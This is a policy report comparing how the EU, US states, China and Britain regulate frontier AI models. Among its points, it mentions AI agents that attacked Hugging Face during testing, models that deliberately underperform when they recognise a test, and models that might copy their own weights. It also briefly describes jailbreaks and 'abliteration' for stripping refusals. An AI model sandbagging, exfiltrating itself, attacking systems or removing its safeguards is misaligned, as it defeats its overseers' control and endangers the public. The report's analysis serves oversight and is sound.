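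The revenue test captures companies with popular products but can miss laboratories funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. If such a laboratory trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, California would require it to report incidents and to publish basic information when it released the model. But it would not need a safety framework or have to assess the dangers of using the model internally. A company whose sales surge in February also does not count as large until the following January. An affiliate's revenue counts only if one company controls the other or both have the same owner, so a rich minority investor does not make a small laboratory count as large.

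An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, also used the $500 million line. It would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). A month later, its two main sponsors proposed a different test in the FRONTIER Act, which defines a large developer as one that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years and had revenue above $50 million in the same period. A higher tier starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Spending is a better sign than revenue of what a laboratory can build, but because the bill requires both, a laboratory with no revenue would not count as a large developer, however much it spent.

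### Release, internal use and research

Most of the EU's duties for model developers depend on "placing on the market", which Article 3 of the AI Act defines as "the first making available" of a model or system in the EU. A second trigger, "putting into service", includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, this trigger applies to AI systems and not to models. A system is a model together with the software that makes it usable, such as a chat window or a set of tools. A company that uses an unreleased model only in its own offices may therefore have put a system into service without placing the model on the market. Because the systemic-risk duties apply to models, they may not cover this internal use.

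Recital 97 in the preamble partly closes this gap. Under it, a company that builds its own model into a system it sells or puts into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The recital excepts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is arguable whether this exception covers an in-house agent that writes code for the company's next model. The agent has no customers of its own, but the company may be unable to build its next product without it.

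Two exclusions for research complicate this further. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a model used for both experiments and customer software does not qualify. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

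The exemption in Article 2(8) also covers commercial work, since the preamble mentions "product-oriented research" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 25*). However, it does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and lawyers dispute whether EU law therefore applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while still under test.

Under California's statute, someone becomes a frontier developer when they start training a frontier model, long before any release. Like the EU, California ties its public transparency report to release. A company must publish the report when it "deploys" a model, which means making the model available to a third party for more than development or evaluation. But large developers must also cover internal use in their safety frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must regularly send the state summaries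 of their assessments. In the text that AGORA reproduces, they must also review the safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally".

This matters most for loss of control, because a company's most capable model is often unseen by outsiders and may have access to the company's code and chips. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use as well. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting that Representative Trahan's rewrite would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and as of 29 November nobody had published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

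### Open weights and fine-tuning by others

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and change the model, and the company can't take it back. The AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from some duties, but not if the model presents systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use. California's definition of "deploy" includes letting third parties copy or modify a model, so it implicitly covers open release. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing the weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new risk assessment.

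Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for systemic-risk models. The rule spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own use from a provider's responsibilities.

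But the compute needed to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. *Thomson* describes a trial of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, that ran on eight chips for fifteen minutes and took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The EU's fallback threshold is almost 700,000 times higher. The model was small, and a larger one would take more compute, but someone could still remove the safeguards from a very capable open model with far less compute than the threshold.

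California's law has no one-third rule. It counts later fine-tuning toward a frontier model's compute, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to cross 10²⁶ operations. This most naturally means that a company making small changes to someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

### Military use and foreign companies

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company operates them. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army still has its ordinary duties for the model, though the army's targeting system is outside the Act. A model built only for a defence ministry is probably outside it too. South Korea also exempts AI intended solely for defence or national security.

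California's exclusion is narrower in form because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. A company that supplies the Pentagon must still publish a safety framework, but the framework doesn't have to cover harm from the federal government's lawful activities. States have little choice, since the US Constitution prevents them from regulating the federal government's operations. In the EU, member states kept control of national security when they drew up the treaties. American and European armed forces can therefore build AI into their weapons without these statutes requiring anyone to assess whether it might start a war.

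Foreign companies get no such exemption. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and recital 97 says that a model can be placed on the market by direct download. The Act also covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU. California's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on location, although a court would still need jurisdiction over the company. The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", and South Korea's law covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users.

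A regulator's main leverage over a foreign developer is the size of the local market, because fines are hard to collect from a company with no local assets. A developer can also stay outside the EU's model rules by not offering its model in the EU. Europeans would then lose access to the model, but they could still be harmed by a pandemic or cyberattack it helped to cause elsewhere.

### Triggers other than compute

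Compute has lasted as a trigger largely because developers know the figure early. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the EU AI Act's preamble, notes that training a large model takes so much planning that a company can tell before training ends that it will cross the EU threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an indirect but objective measure that lets regulators intervene early, but concedes that new training techniques would soon make any fixed number obsolete. Some treaty proposals would go further and ban training above a set threshold, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP across the proposals, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). All these thresholds depend on developers counting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no regime with an independent technical means of checking reported compute or detecting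 unreported training runs.

Capability tests are more closely tied than compute thresholds to the harms the law is meant to prevent. Rules based on them would cover a model that could guide a novice through making a virus, however cheaply its developer had trained it. EU law already defines the covered models by capability, and high training compute only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. But test results arrive after training, when thieves could already steal the model's weights. The results also depend on how much run-time computation testers allow and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities, and a developer hoping to avoid regulation has little reason to try hard. Experts also disagree about what to measure when testing for loss-of-control risks.

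Legislators could also regulate whole companies, such as those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. This would cover unreleased models, run-time computation and a series of small models that are dangerous only in combination. A company could not avoid its duties by keeping each training run just below a threshold. But a small team with an efficient method or a stolen model would not be covered, and a large company would have duties even if none of its models were dangerous. Accountants would also have some discretion over what counts as AI spending. The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly work this way, but they apply only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

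The European Commission can also designate individual models, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. This is the EU's best way to cover a model like DeepSeek's, which performed far better than its compute suggested. But officials have to notice the model, gather evidence and resist pressure from its developer, and by then people may have been using it for months. Companies also find it harder to plan around an official's judgement than around a compute threshold. The American state laws don't give regulators this power, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays outside them until legislators change the definition, even if tests show that it can help build a biological weapon.

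## Duties to assess, publish and submit to outside checks

Developers subject to these laws must look for severe risks in their models, act on what they find and disclose the results. In the EU they report mainly to a regulator, while American states rely more on publication. Neither the EU nor any American state sets a maximum level of risk, so a company largely decides when a model is safe enough to release.

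### The EU's risk process

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate each model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

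The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out a detailed procedure for meeting these duties, though the European Commission says the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Companies that sign the code promise to follow the procedure from a model's development until they retire it.

A signatory begins by writing a safety framework. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, within five business days of approving it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now.

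The company then identifies the model's risks, which always include the four named in the code, and writes scenarios for how each could cause harm. For biological weapons, one scenario might be that a student with no laboratory training uses the model to recreate a known virus.

Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. If those people could find a jailbreak online (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals), the testers need to get past the refusals too. They should also guard against a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly. The full text of the chapter, published by the Future of Life Institute, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company then uses the results and other evidence, such as past incidents, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the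 estimate in figures or in words such as "moderate".

Signatories must also bring in evaluators who do not depend on the company for money or management. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already been through the process, or if they search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. After release, they should give outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally cannot delay publication of the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days.

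Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable by defining measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer might set one tier for a model that speeds up the work of trained virologists and a higher one for a model that can guide a novice through the whole process. The company must add a safety margin, because testers may have missed something and later updates may make the model more capable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company promises not to go on developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This promise goes further than most product-safety rules, since it applies even if the company never sells the model.

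To reduce the risk, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, monitor what users ask for, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or restrict access to vetted customers. The measures it chooses must withstand attempts to defeat them, which is much harder to achieve for a model with open weights.

Signatories must also protect the weights from theft. At a minimum, they must plan for an attack by a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They must plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if they expect one to attack. The code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, so signatories must run models in sealed computing environments to stop them from copying their own weights. These security measures don't apply to a model less capable than one already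 free to download.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. An interim version is enough for the first 15 business days if the office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did. For its most capable models, the company updates the report every six months. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, so the model will probably be on sale already if staff find a serious mistake.

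### Signatories and non-signatories

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

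A company that has not signed the code has the same duties under Article 55, but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with the code's and explains why the differences do not matter. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the same would then apply to them.

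The Commission allowed signatories a year of leniency while they implemented the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Frameworks, reports and audits in the American states

California's SB 53 carries out the recommendations of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal law.

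*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. A developer that uses no outside assessors could probably comply by explaining why. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.

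Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

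Officials receive far more information in the EU than in California, but the public may see less, because signatories to the EU code publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. One drawback is that a company with a precise framework is easier to sue than one with a vague framework. A company can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later.

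New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will require much the same frameworks and reports from January 2027. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, so New York will have specialist staff to read what the developers publish.

The two states differ more on whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the statute. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, and every frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights, as the National Law Review explains. But the protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovers a hidden test result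 may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York employees also depend on general labour law, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

In the EU, a 2019 directive is the main source of protection for whistleblowers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter considered this protection inadequate and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports.

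Illinois goes further than either state on outside checks. SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records, and may find that the company skipped a test or left a copy of the weights on an unprotected server. It is harder to judge whether the promises were good enough, especially as AI auditing barely exists as a profession yet.

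Two California bills from 2025 were meant to address this. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, rules against conflicts of interest and a way for the public to report misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. It would also have given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over harm. Supporters hoped that expert bodies would update their standards faster than legislators could. Critics feared that the bodies would compete for customers by making certificates easy to obtain, and that injured people would then find it harder to win in court.

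### How much risk is acceptable

All of these regimes leave the most important decision to the developer, at least at first.

| Instrument | Status | Outside check | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Act binding, code voluntary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer, though the Commission can disagree |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Binding; New York from January 2027 | None required | The developer |
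| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent audit | The developer, by weighing benefits against risk; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External audit | The developer |

Regulators of older technologies usually set a number for acceptable risk. American nuclear regulators use a guideline of no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Aircraft designers have to show that a failure likely to destroy the plane will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. An AI developer that signs the EU's code must explain its criteria for accepting risk, but the code sets no number, so the developer could in principle accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe from each model.

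If ten companies each release two models a year, each model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Each company could still truthfully report that all its models met the company's own standard. The code asks each signatory to consider the overall systemic risk from a model, but nobody is responsible for adding up the risks across companies.

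There is a reasonable case for not setting a numerical limit yet. Engineers can calculate the chance of a reactor accident from decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have no comparable data on loss of control, so a numerical limit might only encourage them to produce whatever figure satisfied it. The code's tiers avoid this problem by relying on capabilities, which testers can measure. But someone must still decide which capabilities make a model too dangerous to release, and that person usually works for a company that wants to release it.

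The EU is better placed than the states to challenge a company's choice of risk threshold. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can argue that a threshold is too high even if the company followed its own framework exactly. California's Attorney General cannot make that argument. Under the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test, a developer would have an interest in finding that its own product has large benefits.

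### Government testing and voluntary audits

Britain has no statute on frontier models, yet its AI Security Institute is among the world's most experienced testers. The government founded it in 2023, and it has recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs of the EU drafting group cited it as an example to the Commission, crediting its head-hunters, unusually high pay and fast recruitment.

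The institute tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which a company can't lawfully give its own staff. But the institute can't require a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and a developer that dislikes the findings can give it less time or access for the next test.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In 2024 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with the British institute. It too relies on voluntary agreements.

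The 2026 executive order on pre-release review does not give CAISI statutory authority. A president can direct agencies to examine new models before release and can make cooperation attractive to companies that want government contracts, but without a statute, the president can't require a company to hand over a model.

Signatories to the White House accord of September 2026 promised external audits more than a year before the first Illinois audits are due. NDTV Profit's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code. The accord is easier to accept because companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. If the companies do hire auditors, Illinois may benefit because those auditors will have some experience by 2028.

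### The dispute over federal preemption

Because Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, the states have set the rules so far. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to counter those rules. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute, which lawyers call preemption, and a court can strike one down if it is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law.

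The FRONTIER Act is the main attempt at such a statute. It would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but its two main authors no longer agree on how far it should override state law. Representative Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

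Trahan's version would make federal law a minimum. If Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could still require one every year, which it could not do if federal law were also the maximum.

Companies argue for a single set of rules because they release the same model in every state, and safety staff who fill in several versions of the same form have less time for testing. This argument has some force, but the burden is still modest because California, New York and Illinois have copied one another's laws closely. The states can reply that Congress has been slow to act, and that a weak federal law barring stricter state rules would stop them from responding to the next incident. California's SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

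The elections of November 2026 strengthened Trahan's position. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. One of the new members, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, wants a federal law with independently verified safety standards. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, lead a process for testing and verifying models.

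A federal law is still uncertain. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, which means at least four Republicans if every Democrat agrees. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

### The case for disclosure and audit

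The argument for disclosure starts from the fact that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. California's legislators relied on this when they passed SB 53, finding that public trust would benefit from access to what companies learn in their internal research and that the government needs timely and accurate information. Few people dispute this part of the argument.

The information also has to be true. Whistleblowers, auditors and penalties for false statements help ensure this. But an auditor paid by the company has a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before it collapsed in 2001. Accountants at least had agreed rules for measuring profit, whereas AI auditors have no agreed test for loss of control.

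The chairs of the EU drafting group doubted that the AI Office had enough staff to read and understand the reports. In 2025 they called for 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI, because staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

Disclosure reduces risk only if it gives a company a reason to change. In most markets, customers provide that reason by no longer buying products that might hurt them. They have little reason to do this when the risk is catastrophic. A bank that buys the most capable model, for example, gets the full benefit of it but bears only a tiny share of the risk that somebody else will use it to start a pandemic. The pressure to change therefore has to come from employees, insurers, journalists and officials.

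The last premise is that the changes make the world safer overall. If one company delays a dangerous model and a less careful competitor releases a similar one a month later, the delay has achieved little.

### How companies have kept their promises

Studies of voluntary promises give mixed support to this argument. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded 16 companies on promises made to President Biden's administration. The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The grades were based only on public information, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero. To the extent that the low scores reflect a lack of disclosure, they support making disclosure mandatory.

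The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2025 was no more encouraging. A panel of experts gave no company an overall grade above C+, or a grade above D for its plans to prevent existential harm. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so the grades warrant some caution. Both assessments predate SB 53, so they show how companies behaved when nobody could penalise them for breaking their frameworks.

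In an early dispute under SB 53, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public. But the dispute was over what OpenAI had meant by its own rules, which would not have mattered if a regulator had set the rules.

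Anthropic's decision the same month to drop a pledge from its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is harder for supporters of disclosure to explain. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic published the new policy, so outsiders could read and criticise it, and SB 53 requires nothing more when a developer weakens its framework.

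A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models, which may leave everyone worse off. However, only one company can have a significant lead at a time. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would pause at a time, and none would when the race was close. Anthropic has also signed the EU's code, which commits it not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable and makes no exception for companies with close rivals. But the code lets Anthropic propose the standard for acceptable risk, so the AI Office would have to decide whether a competitor's progress can justify a higher risk.

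## Powers to stop a model, withhold chips and make developers pay

A government that considers an AI model too dangerous can forbid its release, withdraw it from the market, halt the training of its successor, or punish the developer after harm occurs. Forbidding release keeps the model from people who would use it to make pathogens, while withdrawing it only limits how many of them get to use it. A model may escape its developer's control before release, and only a power over training and internal use would come early enough to prevent that. Fines and damages follow the harm, but the prospect of paying them can make a developer more careful from the start.

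| Power | EU | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid a release | European Commission, by urgent interim measure | No general power; the Commerce Department can demand an export licence | Cyberspace Administration of China, for services open to the public | No standing power |
| Withdraw a released model | European Commission | Commerce Department, indirectly, through the same licence | Cyberspace Administration | No standing power |
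| Halt training | None in practice | No statute written for this | No rule written for this | No standing power |
| Punish afterwards | European Commission, by fines; national courts, by damages | State attorneys general, by civil penalties; courts, by damages | Cyberspace Administration, police and courts | Courts, under general law |

The powers over training are the weakest in the table. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the EU would not apply the AI Act while a company was testing a model, unless the model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, EU law applies to a loss of control only once it has begun. The Chinese government could probably stop a training run by telling the company to stop, but it has no published rule for doing so.

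British ministers have no specific power to stop an AI model, so they would have to adapt general emergency powers. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, and they could perhaps use these to shut down a data centre in Britain. But the regulations lapse after 30 days, and developers train most leading models abroad.

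American states can punish developers but can't stop them from releasing a model. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a 2026 amendment removed the ban. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

### How the European Commission can act against a model

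The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), but national data-protection authorities can still ban the processing of personal data. The office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and to use its formal powers if these fail.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents a developer must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer can have its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

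The Commission sent its first requests in the week beginning 24 August 2026. On 26 August the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This fits the date of 24 August given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. The date of 29 August given by Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, is therefore too late.

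The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked them how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It sent separate questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. The AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs of the EU drafting group had asked for.

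If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), describes the access a developer may have to provide. This can include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, and the Commission may require more access than the developer's own staff have. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do, because the developer could otherwise learn the test questions and train the next version to pass.

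Article 93 contains the strongest powers. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article calls these requirements "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. If the developer promises to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

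These steps could take months, which is too long if a company plans to release a dangerous model next week. The August regulation therefore allows interim measures in urgent cases, on preliminary evidence of a breach and before formal proceedings begin. These measures expressly include keeping a model off the market. A developer might challenge this power in court, because an implementing regulation ranks below the AI Act and can't add to the powers the Act grants.

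Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to a company that hides information or refuses access to its model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. A developer that earns much more than 3% of its turnover in Europe might find it cheaper to pay a single fine than to withdraw its model.

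By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined anyone or withdrawn a model. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's agent incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

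Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Recalling a model also has little effect if its weights are open.

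### China's assessment before release

China is the only one of the four that routinely checks models before the public can use them. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file it with the authorities before opening any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. This filing works much like a licence, because the company can't open the service until the Cyberspace Administration accepts the file.

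The company first tests its model, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there run their own tests and pass the file to the national office. A technical standard published in 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

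This screening covers catastrophic risk only slightly. Under the standard, developers should watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But none of the standard's numerical tests measures these abilities, and the pass marks are far too low for them. If a model refuses a request for help with a pathogen 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks in 20 different ways has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting an answer.

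The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and use a dangerous model internally without filing anything. But China already has officials and a procedure for reviewing public services, and it routinely makes companies wait before releasing them. It could screen for catastrophic risk by adding tests to the standard, while the United States would first have to pass a law.

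### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used a letter to take two of the world's most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, off the market. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before making the models available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

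The legal basis was export control. Rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let Commerce tell a single company that a particular item needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule, through what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The same rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce had previously advised companies that using a computer over the internet was a service, not an export, so applying the rules to people typing questions into a chatbot was a large step. The law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented.

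Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. It would otherwise have had to determine every user's nationality. The European Commission warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

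The order lasted 18 days. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His decision did not settle whether the earlier letter had been lawful. That letter would have been hard to challenge in court, because the 2018 statute exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review.

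The order showed that the US government can stop a released model within a day, faster than the EU's normal procedure allows. But export control is a poor substitute for a safety law. It depends on who receives a model, so an American who wanted to build a weapon would not have needed a licence. It also would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally. Commerce did not have to publish a standard the models had failed, so other developers could not learn how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic said the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments as part of a statutory process", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

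### Chip export controls

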